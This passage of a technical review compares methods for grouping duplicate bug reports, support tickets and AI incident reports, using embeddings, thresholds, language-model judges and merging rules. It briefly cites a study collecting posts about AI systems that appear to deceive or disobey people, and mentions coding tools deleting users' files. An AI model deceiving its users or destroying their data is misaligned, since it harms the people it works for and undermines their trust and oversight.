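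It isn't clear whether adding word matching to embeddings helps. When Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu added BM25 word matching to a single trained model, its Recall@10 fell from 40.0% to 29.6%. But *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026), which links problem reports to the code changes that fixed them, got its highest recall by merging a BM25 ranking with an embedding ranking. BM25 probably helps more when the embedding model is general-purpose and likely to miss rare names and codes. Such models can also perform poorly on short texts. In *GitBugs* (2025), which used only the one-line summaries of bug reports, embeddings ranked a known duplicate in the top ten in 61% of cases.

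Large language models can help by rewriting the texts before the search. In *CUPID* (2023), ChatGPT picks keywords out of long bug reports. The ByteDance system that Liu and colleagues describe summarises each support ticket before calculating its embedding, and ASTRA spells out acronyms in the stored tickets. In *LLM-Augmented Ticket Aggregation for Low-cost Mobile OS Defect Resolution*, Sun, Hao and Wang have a language model extract the most informative details before another program groups the tickets. Their system processed more than 200,000 tickets at a phone software company, and the engineers who sort tickets worked 3.78 times as fast. That gain comes from the whole system, so the extraction step may account for only part of it.

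Language models can also check a shortlist after the search. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reorder candidate crash reports. This improved the ranking, but an embedding model trained on crash data still did better. A newer language model might well match it. No model can pick the right record from a shortlist that doesn't include it, so the first search has to be broad. *PROBE* therefore sends a pair of bug reports to its AI judge if any one of six quick similarity measures is high enough. On data not used to set the thresholds, this filter let through 472 of 474 duplicates.

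Some tests of language models reveal little because every case has the same expected answer. In *ChatGPT* (2023), a study of the chatbot on programming tasks, ChatGPT recognised six of ten duplicate pairs. The test included no other pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored ten. *TianoForge* (2026) reports a perfect score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 75 bug reports, but none had a labelled duplicate, so a program that never found any duplicates would have scored the same.

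### The AI Incident Database's first matching tool

The AIID has used embeddings since 2022, when it had about 1,600 reports. In *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022) describe a tool they built as students at Oregon State University. It uses Longformer, a language model for long documents, to turn the first 2,000 tokens of a report (very roughly 2,000 words) into an embedding. Each incident's embedding is the average of its reports' embeddings. The tool compares the new report's embedding with every incident's by cosine similarity and returns the closest incidents. Editors used it to check whether an event was already in the database, and anyone who pasted an article into the submission form could see the suggestions.

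Broce and colleagues tested the tool by removing one report at a time from its incident and checking whether it could match the report to that incident again. It succeeded about 94% of the time, but they don't specify whether the correct incident had to rank first or only near the top. The test can't include incidents with a single report, because removing that report leaves nothing to match it to.

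Broce and colleagues suspected that incidents with few reports were less likely to get high similarity scores. Averaging the reports' embeddings could explain this. Ten articles about the warehouse accident all mention the bear repellent but differ in style and side topics, so the differences partly cancel out and the average represents the event fairly well. With only one article, the embedding also reflects whatever else the journalist mentioned. A new incident typically starts with one report, so the tool may have been weakest when the next few articles were coming in.

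The tool also gave odd results for texts of only a few sentences, so the submission form required at least 256 characters. A ticket like ticket A would have been too short.

Zhang and colleagues compare a new bug report with every report in a group and use the highest score instead of the average. In the AIID, one very similar article would then be enough to bring up an incident, even if the rest of the coverage is about a later lawsuit. But one atypical article could also more easily bring up the wrong incident.

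### Russo and colleagues' experiment

Russo and colleagues carried out the most detailed test so far. They took an October 2024 copy of the AIID and removed the AI issues, which left 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. For each report, a program ranked all 815 incidents by comparing the report's title and text with the title and short description that editors had written for each incident. Even an incident with only one report therefore had a summary to match against.

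Russo and colleagues used 75% of the data for training, 12.5% for choosing settings and 12.5%, or 475 reports, for the final test. They trained all the cross-encoders and embedding models on AIID data. BM25 needs no training on the incidents. In "BM25+T5", a language model called T5 generates likely search queries to supplement the text.

| Method | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.584 | 0.666 |
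| BM25+T5 | 0.704 | 0.790 |
| Cross-encoder (quora-roberta-base) | 0.513 | 0.741 |
| Cross-encoder (ms-marco-MiniLM) | 0.666 | 0.837 |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-distilbert) | 0.974 | 0.988 |
| Embeddings (all-mpnet-base) | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-MiniLM) | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-MiniLM), titles only | 0.772 | 0.855 |

The best embedding model ranked the correct incident in its top three for all but about nine of the 475 reports. Its MRR was 0.963, so the correct incident usually came first. When the model was given only titles, the correct incident fell outside the top three for more than a fifth of the reports. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that bug report tools need the description as well as the summary. A headline such as "Amazon accident sends workers to hospital" could belong to several incidents, but the article is likely to include identifying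 details such as the town and the bear repellent involved.

Text length made little difference. Reports shorter than the median had an Accuracy@3 of 0.989, and longer ones had 0.973. Broce and colleagues' tool had trouble with texts of a few sentences, but even the shorter half of the AIID's reports is probably mostly complete articles, so the two findings are compatible. Longer articles may do slightly worse because they cover more side topics, or because small embedding models typically cut off a text after a few hundred words.

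Contrary to expectation, BM25 did not perform best on a small database. The deep learning tools that Zhang and colleagues tested had to learn mostly from a project's own bug reports. The models that Russo and colleagues used had already been trained on very large collections of general text, which is similar to news articles.

### How hard was the test?

An Accuracy@3 of 0.982 is far above any result in the ticket and bug report studies, partly because the task is easier. Russo and colleagues' program chose from 815 incidents, while Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu's searched more than 130,000 tickets. Articles about the same event also tend to repeat the company, place and unusual details, whereas tickets A and C have no words in common. Russo and colleagues' test setup probably raised the score too.

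The biggest limitation is that every test report had a correct incident to find. In practice, many submissions are about events not yet in the database, and a ranking program will suggest three existing incidents for those too. The test can't show whether an editor could tell from the scores that all three are wrong.

Each of the 815 incidents had a first report, and when it arrived there was usually no existing incident to match it with. The editor then wrote the incident's title and description, largely from that report. Some of the test reports must have been first reports, and if Russo and colleagues drew them at random, around 100 of the 475 would be. The program had to match each of these with a summary of the same article, which is much easier than matching it with a summary of a different article. Russo and colleagues don't mention removing first reports from the test.

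Reports of one incident could also end up in both the training data and the test data. The three parts add up to 3,805, the total number of reports, and Russo and colleagues don't mention keeping reports of the same incident together, so they probably split the data report by report. If so, when an incident has two reports and one is in the test data, the other has a 75% chance of being in the training data. When an incident has five reports, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is over 99%. If one of the 17 warehouse reports were in the test data, the model would already have trained on about 12 of the others, each paired with the correct incident.

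This may be fair. If the AIID retrained such a model regularly, the model would have seen earlier articles about an old case by the time a court ruled on it. But it wouldn't have seen any about an incident that began yesterday, and most news articles appear soon after an incident begins. The telecom results may have a similar weakness. The sizes of Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu's three data sets add up to their total number of linked pairs, and one ticket can be part of several pairs, so the same ticket may appear in more than one set.

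Another experiment by Russo and colleagues suggests that the overlap doesn't explain everything. They sorted the training reports by date and trained the best model on the first 571, then on the first 1,142, and so on up to 2,855, using the same test reports each time.

| Training reports | Accuracy@3 | Accuracy@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 571 | 0.921 | 0.975 |
| 1,142 | 0.940 | 0.990 |
| 1,713 | 0.883 | 0.931 |
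| 2,284 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| 2,855 | 0.953 | 0.975 |

The model still reached 0.921 when trained on only the 571 oldest reports. Most test reports probably concerned incidents that were not among those 571, so the model must have matched reports of incidents it hadn't trained on. This is encouraging for a small database, although the advantage from first reports and their summaries would remain.

The figures only weakly support Russo and colleagues' conclusion that performance improves consistently with more data. Accuracy@3 drops by almost six percentage points at the third step, and Accuracy@10 is the same at the end as at the beginning. The last row is also hard to reconcile with the main result, since both used about 2,855 training reports but one gave 0.953 and the other 0.982. That difference is nearly as large as the whole gain from using five times as much training data, so it may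 be mostly chance or the result of a different split.

The experiment also does not show how well the model would handle future reports. Only the training reports were in date order, and some test reports could be older than the ones the model trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by testing on data from a later year.

Russo and colleagues didn't test an embedding model without the training, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement over BM25 came from training. The results for tickets are too mixed to show this, because training made an enormous difference for telecom tickets and none for Pereira and colleagues' IT tickets. If a model without the training did nearly as well on AI incidents, the AIID could use one and not have to retrain it as the database grows.

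If a report's incident is already in the database, that incident would probably still be among the first three suggestions in most cases, but less than 98% of the time. The task has also become harder since October 2024. The AIID's highest incident ID is now more than twice 815, the number of incidents in the test, and many newer incidents are deepfake scams and invented court citations that closely resemble one another. Russo and colleagues don't break down errors by incident type, so the nine or so misses could all involve incidents of this kind.

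A more realistic test would replay the database's history. The program would start with the incidents as they stood on some past date and receive every later report in order of arrival. For each report, it could use only the descriptions that existed when the report arrived. Some reports would be about new events, and the correct answer for those would be that none of the suggestions fits.

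## Deciding what is new and grouping reports into incidents

A ranking program suggests existing incidents even when a report describes an event that the AIID has never recorded. About one report in four described such an event when it arrived, because the database has about four reports per incident and one of them had to be the first.

After the ranking, someone still has to decide whether the new report belongs to any existing record. And when a program compares thousands of reports with each other, the matches overlap and sometimes conflict, so it also needs a rule for dividing the reports into incidents.

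### Turning a score into a decision

News researchers use the term "first story detection" for deciding whether a document is the first to report an event. *Parameterizing Kterm Hashing* (2022) describes the usual method, in which a program calculates a novelty score for each document in a stream and treats any document that scores above a fixed threshold as reporting a new event. With embeddings, the novelty score can be 1 minus the document's similarity to the closest earlier document.

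Comparing each new document with every earlier one takes a long time on a large news stream. Kterm hashing is faster. It stores all the word combinations from earlier documents in a single memory and measures what share of a new document's combinations are missing from it. But it can't identify which earlier event a repeat belongs to, and an incident editor needs to know that. The AIID has fewer than 2,000 incidents, so a program can easily compare a report with all of them.

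The harder problem is choosing the threshold. Suppose four reports arrive, and a program finds the closest existing incident for each.

| New report | Closest incident | Similarity | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second article about a warehouse accident | The same accident | 0.93 | Attach |
| Deepfake scam with a new victim | An earlier scam with the same celebrity's face | 0.90 | Create a new incident |
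| Lawsuit over a car crash | The same crash | 0.84 | Attach |
| Unusual chatbot failure | An unrelated chatbot failure | 0.55 | Create a new incident |

With a threshold of 0.88, the program handles the first and last reports correctly. It attaches the new scam report to the wrong incident (a false merge) and creates a second record for the crash when it processes the lawsuit report (a false split). Raising the threshold to 0.92 fixes only the false merge, and lowering it to 0.80 fixes only the false split. No threshold works for all four reports, because the new scam resembles the old scam more than the lawsuit resembles the first news of the crash.

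A language model can decide instead of relying on the number. In *TianoForge*, the model reads a new bug report with a list of candidates and answers yes or no to whether the report duplicates any of them. Whoever writes the model's instructions still faces the same trade-off when deciding what it should do if it is unsure.

### How TickIt recognises a repeated problem

TickIt, the ByteDance system for support tickets on Volcano Engine, combines a language model with a threshold. It works in five steps:

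1. Whenever there is a new message in a ticket's conversation, a language model decides whether the problem is serious enough to escalate, meaning to pass on to engineers or managers.
2. If it is, the model summarises the problem and names the cloud product involved, if it can.
3. An embedding model converts the summary into an embedding, and TickIt compares this with the embeddings of all open tickets that it has already escalated.
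4. If the highest cosine similarity is above the threshold, TickIt links the new ticket to the earlier one. Otherwise it sends an alert about a new problem.
5. After making a link, the language model rewrites the earlier ticket's description to cover what all the linked tickets have in common. TickIt uses the new description for later comparisons.

(One sentence in the paper has the two outcomes of step 4 the wrong way round, but the discussion of the results only makes sense in this order.)

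The product name matters because the same words can describe very different problems. Liu and colleagues give the example "Multiple instances have encountered errors", which could be critical if the instances are GPU servers, but for batch jobs on a data platform often just means that some jobs failed after several attempts.

The rewriting in step 5 could help with cases like the mail server outage. The ticket "Customer invoices not arriving" has little in common with the alert "volume E 100% full". But once a person or a program has linked the Outlook complaint to the disk alert, their shared description might be "mail server disk full, users cannot connect, messages delayed". The invoice ticket is closer to that description than to either the complaint or the alert.

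From August to December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Analysts gave feedback on 472 of the escalations, and about 81% of it was positive. Of the escalated tickets that Liu and colleagues labelled for testing, 14.7% were duplicates. If these were the 472 tickets with feedback, the test set had only about 69 duplicates.

The table gives the results for several thresholds. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, normally 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

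| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.945 | 0.806 | 0.865 |
| 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.847 | 0.879 |
| 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.870 |
| 0.95 | 0.910 | 0.829 | 0.849 |

The best F1 was 0.879 at a threshold of 0.88, which ByteDance now uses in production. The reported precision falls as the threshold rises, which looks odd because a higher threshold leaves only the most similar pairs and should normally raise precision.

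The scoring method probably explains this. Liu and colleagues treat each distinct problem as a category and check whether each ticket is in the right one, rather than counting correct and incorrect links. Suppose tickets 1 and 2 are about one outage and ticket 3 is about another. A program with a very high threshold links none of them, so it makes no false links. But it puts ticket 2 alone in a third category that shouldn't exist, and the precision of that category is zero. Liu and colleagues say that a high threshold inflates the number of separate problems in this way. They also say that the program may wrongly link tickets with the same symptoms but different causes, even at a fairly high threshold.

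This makes the scores hard to compare with those of other systems. They are also less impressive than they look, because a program that never linked anything would get the 85.3% of tickets that were not duplicates right. On a harder test that included only problems with more than one linked ticket, F1 was 0.706 without the rewriting step and 0.749 with it. Precision with rewriting was perfect but recall was only 0.642, so most of the remaining errors were probably missed links.

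Engineers fixed problems 39% faster on average when TickIt had escalated the ticket than when a person had. The two sets of tickets may have differed in other ways, and the figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show that removing duplicates sped up the fixes.

### Records that never close

TickIt removes closed tickets from its pool of possible matches, which keeps the pool small. AI incident records stay open for years, so the AIID's pool keeps growing, and so does the chance of a false match.

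If each unrelated record has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of n records does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10,000, the chance of a false match is 1% with 100 open tickets, about 8% with the 815 incidents in Russo and colleagues' experiment, and about 17% with 1,828 incidents (the AIID's highest ID in mid-November). The formula assumes that records are independent, which they aren't. The risk is much higher for a report of a new deepfake scam, because the database contains so many similar scams, and lower for a report of an unusual accident. In both cases the risk grows with the database, so a threshold that worked well in 2024 could be too low now.

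One remedy is to stop matching new reports to a record after a set time. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), a study of how stock prices react to news, groups articles about a company by the similarity of their titles and summaries, with a threshold of 0.80. It then checks whether each day's groups continue an open story. Each type of news has its own limit on how long a story can stay open, set at the age where further matches become rare. The study found that 55% of articles were follow-up coverage.

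That study also compares later articles with a fixed average of the first day's coverage, whereas TickIt keeps rewriting its descriptions. After a false merge, a rewritten description also covers the wrong event, which makes the next false merge more likely. A fixed average avoids this problem, but it may have little in common with an article about a lawsuit two years later.

Two studies of AI incidents also use time limits. Allmendinger and colleagues look for possible duplicates among records dated within 45 days of each other. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects social media posts about AI systems that appear to deceive or disobey people, uses a 60-day window in one step.

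Such limits suit social media posts better than court cases. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, the database date falls a median of 117 days after the harm began, among records where both dates are known. If one database dates an event by the harm and another by a news report four months later, the two records fall outside a 45-day window. Allmendinger and colleagues partly avoid this by first joining records that share a source article or an AIID number, whatever their dates. A softer rule would require more similarity as the gap in time grows, so a very close match could still connect a lawsuit to an old crash.

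Thresholds can't be copied from one system to another. Allmendinger and colleagues use a cosine similarity threshold of only 0.2, but they calculate similarity from TF-IDF weights, and embeddings often give unrelated texts a much higher score. A threshold of 0.2 would accept almost everything as a duplicate in TickIt, and one of 0.88 would reject most real duplicates in a TF-IDF system. Anyone who changes the embedding model has to choose the threshold again.

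### Four reports and two merging rules

So far the program has compared one new report with existing records. A project that starts with unsorted articles also has to group them into incidents. The usual approach is to decide whether each pair of reports describes the same event, and then combine the matching pairs into groups.

Suppose there are four reports. The first three are about the bear repellent accident in Robbinsville, and the fourth is about an invented accident in another warehouse:

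- Report 1 is a local article from the day of the accident.
- Report 2 is a national article from the next day.
- Report 3 is a long feature about warehouse robots that opens with the accident.
- Report 4 is about a robot that crushed a worker's hand in Ohio.

The program correctly links reports 1, 2 and 3 with each other, but it also links 3 with 4 because both discuss injuries from warehouse robots. Transitive merging puts two reports in the same group whenever a chain of links connects them, so all four become one incident and the Ohio accident is no longer counted separately. Under the complete-link rule, a report can join a group only if it is linked to every report already in it. Report 4 has no link to 1 or 2, so it stays separate.

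The complete-link rule wrongly separates reports 1 and 3 if the program also misses the link between them. The program goes through the reports in order and puts 1 and 2 together. Report 3 can't join them, so it starts a new group, which report 4 can then join.

| Links found | Transitive merging | Complete-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} and {4} |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |

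The second row has both a false split and a false merge. The result also depends on the order in which the program processes the reports. If it starts with reports 2 and 3, it gets {2, 3}, {1} and {4}, which has a false split but no false merge.

Transitive merging can work if false links are rare. *PROBE* uses it to combine bug reports, but only after an AI judge has confirmed each pair under a strict definition of a duplicate. The danger of false links is well known in record linkage, the statistical matching of records by fields such as date and place. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a warning by Gu and colleagues that one false match can spread when a program combines several rounds of matching transitively. It also describes an alternative, weighted cluster editing, which adds and removes links until the groups are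 consistent. In the second row of the table, this method could drop the weak link between 3 and 4 and add the missing one between 1 and 3 if the weights favoured those changes.

### RiskNet's 264,776 reports

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, tried both merging rules on AI incident reports. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested bug report tools.) They started with about 683 million records, mostly news articles, and used keywords and a language model to find 777,100 reports about AI risks. About a third of these, 264,776, described a specific event. To qualify, a report had to identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a date or place.

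This filter makes grouping easier, but it loses some evidence. In a test on 2,000 articles, it found only 76% of those that human annotators considered event reports. It would probably reject an article about a can that "fell off a shelf" if the rest of the text didn't mention a machine either.

Comparing every report with every other would require about 35 billion comparisons, so RiskNet starts with two quick searches for each report. The first uses an embedding of the full text. The second leaves out most of an article's background by using an embedding of details that a language model extracted, such as the actors, the AI system, the cause and the result. Each search returns 150 candidates. The two lists overlap, so a report has between 150 and 300 candidates.

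A classifier then estimates the probability that a report and a candidate describe the same incident. One part checks whether seven categories match, including the type and severity of harm, and measures the similarity of ten text fields. The other part is a small neural network that detects more complicated patterns in the embeddings of those ten fields. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the classifier on more than 6,700 AIID and AIAAIC reports that editors had already grouped into more than 2,000 incidents. For each matching pair, the training data included three non-matching pairs from the top of the search results, so the classifier had to learn to distinguish similar events.

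Zhang, Ye and colleagues first tried transitive merging, which put more than 260,000 reports in one cluster. That is about 98% of all the reports, if they used the same collection for both methods. They switched to the complete-link rule and got 54,386 clusters, averaging 4.87 reports each. About 30% of the clusters contained a single report, and two thirds had between 2 and 20.

These sizes are at least plausible, since their average is not far from the AIID's. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) used a labelled set of 6,400 general news articles on 4,028 stories, or about 1.6 per story, and only 40 stories had more than ten articles. That set covers less than two weeks, so it excludes later coverage, which lowers its average.

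RiskNet's largest cluster has 151 reports, which may be a result of its search limit, though it could be a coincidence. If both searches return the same 150 candidates, a report can be linked to at most 150 others, so the largest possible cluster has 151 reports. Zhang, Ye and colleagues chose the limit because incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports. A worldwide scandal could have thousands. The program would have to split it into many clusters, and a reader who counted clusters would mistake it for many incidents.

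### Why half the links can be wrong

In RiskNet's test, the precision of the links was only 0.506, so almost half the pairs that the classifier linked were about different incidents. The finished clusters still scored 0.895 out of 1. Link precision understates how good the classifier is, but the cluster score does not reflect some of the mistakes.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues evaluated 244,489 pairs, and their classifier linked 14,959 of them. Its precision was 0.506, so about 7,569 of these links were correct and about 7,390 were wrong. Its recall was 0.822, so the correct links made up 82.2% of the true matches, of which there were about 9,208. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

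| | Same incident | Different incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 7,569 | 7,390 | 14,959 |
| Not linked | 1,639 | 227,891 | 229,530 |
| Total | 9,208 | 235,281 | 244,489 |

The classifier mistakenly links 7,390 of 235,281 unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of about 3.1%. Because there are more than 25 unrelated pairs for every true match, even this small error rate produces about as many wrong links as right ones.

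A false-positive rate of 3.1% is also enough to explain the giant cluster. With 150 to 300 candidates, a report would have about five to nine false links. In the simplest model of random networks, a giant group forms once members average more than one link each, and at five links it contains about 99% of them. RiskNet's false links aren't random, and the early experiment may have used different settings, but the model's figure is very close to the 98% that Zhang, Ye and colleagues found. Transitive merging would be safe with this many candidates only if the false-positive rate were well below 1%.

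The complete-link rule removes most false links. An unrelated report needs five false links to join a group of five reports. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be about 3 in 100 million. But real errors tend to occur together, because a report that resembles one article about a scam probably resembles the others too. Incidents with only one report are the most likely to disappear, since the rule gives them no extra protection and a single false link is enough to merge one with another report.

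The cluster score also treats incidents differently from the pair score. For each true incident, the evaluation picks one predicted cluster and calculates

2 × number of shared reports / (size of the incident + size of the cluster)

It uses the best overall assignment, with no cluster used twice, and averages the scores over all true incidents. In the four-report example, transitive merging gives one cluster of four. The Robbinsville accident is matched to that cluster and scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86. The Ohio accident has no cluster left and scores 0, so the average is 0.43. The complete-link result, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, scores 0.80 for Robbinsville and 0.67 for Ohio, with an average of 0.73.

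Every incident has the same weight in this average. Large incidents dominate the pair score, since an incident with 40 reports has 780 pairs and an incident with two reports has one. A classifier that does badly on a few large incidents and well on many small ones can therefore have a poor pair score and a good cluster score.

The cluster score is also lenient towards false splits. If a program divides an incident with ten reports into groups of eight and two, the group of eight scores 0.89 and the group of two doesn't count. RiskNet produced 476 clusters for 351 true incidents. Because each incident can be assigned only one cluster, at least 125 clusters (26%) were left over. In a public database, each would look like an additional incident. The total could also hide some false merges, because each false merge lowers the number of clusters and offsets a false split.

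The complete-link rule is likely to split many incidents because it requires a link between every pair of reports in an incident. If the classifier finds each true link with a probability of 0.822 and its errors are independent, it finds all three links in an incident with three reports 56% of the time. An incident with five reports has ten links, and the classifier finds them all only 14% of the time. Zhang, Ye and colleagues partly make up for this with a low threshold, linking any pair with an estimated probability of at least 0.20. They write that a small number of clusters may still be split or merged wrongly, but a quarter is more than a small number.

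The test may also be easier than the real task. Its reference incidents came from the AIID and AIAAIC, which supplied only about 2% of the 264,776 reports, while two thirds of the reports came from a commercial collection of Chinese news. If the ratio of 476 clusters to 351 incidents held for the whole collection, the 54,386 clusters would correspond to about 40,000 incidents, but nobody has checked this. Clusters are still a far better basis for counting incidents than articles are.

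### The cost of a wrong decision

At a service desk, a false split usually does little harm, because an engineer gets a second alert about a known outage and closes it. A false merge can be serious, because TickIt then treats a new outage as an old one and alerts nobody. Customers may have to wait until someone notices that the outage is new.

Allmendinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion for AI incidents. They instruct their language model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident, whereas a missed merge only leaves a duplicate. An editor who notices two records of one crash can combine them later, but a wrong merge leaves no second record to notice. The victims of one event may also be listed under another, and a researcher who looks up the missing event may conclude that it was never added to the database.

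The threshold should reflect these costs. Let p be the probability that two reports describe the same event, M the cost of a false merge and S the cost of a false split. Merging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M and keeping the reports apart costs p × S, so merging is better only if

p > M / (M + S)

If a false merge and a missed match are equally bad, the program should merge two reports whenever the probability of a match, p, is above 0.5. If a false merge is nine times as bad, it should merge them only when p is above 0.9. Both rules need a realistic estimate of p, which a classifier may not provide. A quarter of RiskNet's training pairs were true matches, compared with about 4% of its test pairs, so its scores may overestimate p in ordinary use.

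Allmendinger and colleagues added several protections against false merges. They trust the AIID's and AIAAIC's editors more than the software, so when the language model divides a cluster into incidents, it is not allowed to combine two records from those databases. They check such pairs separately. If the model classifies two records as the same incident, they run it on the pair twice more without showing it the first answer, and use the majority result.

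Suppose the model wrongly answers "same" for 10% of unrelated pairs and correctly answers "same" for 90% of true matches. If its three answers were independent, the whole procedure would accept only 1.9% of unrelated pairs and still accept 89.1% of true matches. But repeated runs of one model often make the same mistake, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The procedure never rechecks a pair that the model judged different, which makes sense if false splits matter less than false merges.

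False splits matter more to someone counting incidents. If a viral story ends up as ten incidents, AI may appear to cause more harm in months when journalists pay it more attention. *Scheming in the wild* therefore merges more readily. After grouping similar posts, it combines groups that involve the same AI product (such as "Claude") and the same type of action (such as "deleted data") within 60 days, if their texts are similar enough. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand.

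This method can find two very different descriptions of one event. But if two people lose files to the same coding tool a month apart, it might count them as one incident, although the AIID would treat them as two, possibly as variants. *Scheming in the wild* acknowledges that its total could be too high or too low. If a database publishes only the merged total, researchers can't separate the incidents. If it also keeps the individual reports and the links between them, each researcher can choose a stricter or looser rule for grouping them.

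### The editor's part in the decision

At the AIID, an editor decides whether a report describes a new incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to do all the searches listed in the guide before concluding that an event is missing from the database, including a search in a copy of the database if one is available.

Their clearest rules on similarity scores concern the names of companies, people, products and groups, which the database calls entities. A tool lists pairs of entities whose names are similar, using a threshold that editors can adjust. The guide calls the list a queue for review and warns editors never to merge two entities based on the similarity percentage alone. A company and its product may have nearly identical names, as may two countries' ministries of education. Before merging, an editor has to open both pages and compare the incidents each entity appears in.

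The ordinary interface has no way to undo an entity merge. The tool replaces the deleted entity in every incident that mentions it, so one mistake can affect dozens of records. According to the guide, an editor who discovers a bad merge should stop editing and preserve the affected records, because a repair may require restoring data from outside the interface. Creating the deleted entity again could make things worse. A bad merge would also make duplicate reports harder to find, since editors use entity pages to look for existing incidents.

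A human check only helps if the editor makes a decision about each report. Atherton and McGregor warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust suggestions, summaries or search results without checking them. A good ranking tool could make this bias worse because its first suggestion is usually right. Suppose 100 reports arrive, 25 of them about new events, and the tool always ranks the correct incident first when there is one. An editor who accepted every first suggestion would be right 75 times but would attach the 25 reports about new events to existing incidents, with no obvious sign that the new incidents were missing.

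The guide's main safeguard is to open the source and compare the text itself. An interface could support this by always including "none of these" among the choices and showing the date, place and people involved next to each suggestion. It could also hide the similarity score until the editor has decided. *PROBE* similarly gives its AI judge the two bug reports but not the similarity measures that selected them. When the reports still leave room for doubt, the editor can ask for a review, which a single threshold doesn't allow.

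## Matching on system records and structured fields

An editor or a program that compares two texts can only use what the texts contain. In the mail server example, nothing in "Outlook stuck on 'Trying to connect'" or "Customer invoices not arriving" points to a full disk. Customers in the 2021 Azure failure also didn't know that the disk management service was behind their problems.

Cloud providers can work around this because they also have system records. Two tickets with no words in common may each still match something the system recorded at the time.

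### How iPACK uses alerts

iPACK is a method that Liu and colleagues developed with Microsoft for the Azure tickets. (They are a different team from the one behind TickIt.) It relies on alerts, the automatic messages that monitoring software sends when a measurement looks wrong. Applied to the mail server, it would work like this:

1. It parses the alerts. An alert mixes fixed wording with details that vary, such as server names and percentages. Without the details, "mail-02 volume E 100% full" and "mail-05 volume D 98% full" become the same type of alert, "volume full".
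2. It groups the alerts that belong to one service incident, using past data on which types occur together. "Volume full" might often come with "message queue too long" and "login timeout".
3. It links each ticket to an alert group. A trained model might connect the Outlook complaint with "login timeout" and the missing invoices with "message queue too long".
4. It puts tickets together if they are linked to the same alert group.

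The two tickets still don't resemble each other, but each resembles an alert, and the system's own history connects the alerts.

Liu and colleagues tested iPACK on three datasets from Azure's live operation. Its F1 was between 0.871 and 0.935, which was 12.4% to 31.2% higher than the earlier methods they compared it with. Most earlier research had relied on similar wording to identify duplicate tickets.

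iPACK depends on alerts, so if customers notice a failure that no monitor has detected, it has nothing to link their tickets to. If it wrongly groups the alerts from two separate failures, it merges all the tickets about both, which is a bigger mistake than one false link between two tickets.

### Alerts that seldom occur

Grouping alerts by how often they have occurred together requires a long history of alerts. Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems*, point out that iPACK and similar methods may be inaccurate for rare alerts, which often signal the most serious problems.

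Their example is a failure from January 2023. The voltage of a solid-state drive dropped too low, so some disk operations stalled. Monitors then reported, one after another, a faulty storage process, an unhealthy storage node and an abnormal storage cluster. Finally, the number of successful connections to Redis, a database service, fell. The first alert, about voltage, shares no wording with the last, and some of the alerts in between were too rare for statistical analysis.

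Engineers at this cloud provider keep a document of three or four pages on each type of alert, with its possible causes and its effects on other parts of the system. Kuang and colleagues' system, COLA, uses these documents when statistics don't show that two alerts are related. It separates the alerts by region, divides them into overlapping ten-minute windows, and scores each pair by how closely the two alerts are related in time and place. It treats pairs with a positive score as related. For the rest, a language model summarises the documents for both alerts and decides whether one alert could explain the other, or whether both could have the same cause.

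The order matters because the language model needed more than ten seconds to summarise one document, and a large failure can trigger many alerts at once. On three data sets totalling 500,000 alerts, COLA's F1 was between 0.901 and 0.930.

### A map of which services depend on each other

*Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* describes a third approach, DiLink, which Microsoft researchers tested on 610 of the company's services. DiLink links related service incidents rather than related customer tickets. Some links connect two reports of the same failure, and others connect a failure to the failures it caused.

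DiLink uses a map of more than 5,500 dependencies between services. Part of the map comes from technical records, such as which services share resources. The researchers added the rest from past incidents, connecting two services if engineers had linked an incident in one to an incident in the other. For each incident, DiLink computes one embedding from the text and another from the part of the map within three steps of the affected service.

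Joining the two lists of numbers made the results worse, because the text and map embeddings came from separate models that had arranged incidents in unrelated ways. DiLink therefore aligns the text embeddings with the map embeddings. Let S contain the text embeddings for a batch of incidents and G the map embeddings. DiLink finds the orthogonal matrix R closest to SᵀG and multiplies S by R. This can rotate or mirror the text embeddings but doesn't change the distances between them, so incidents with similar texts stay close together.

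The researchers trained DiLink on incidents from the first nine months of 2022 and tested it on the last three.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and basic fields only | 0.765 | 0.896 | 0.825 |
| Text and map, simply joined | 0.720 | 0.908 | 0.803 |
| Text and map, scored separately and averaged | 0.737 | 0.961 | 0.834 |
| Text and map, aligned (best version of DiLink) | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.963 |

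When the researchers removed all connections from the map, F1 fell to about the level of the text-only method. For incidents in different product groups, such as Outlook and Teams, the text-only method found 67% of the links and DiLink found about 96%.

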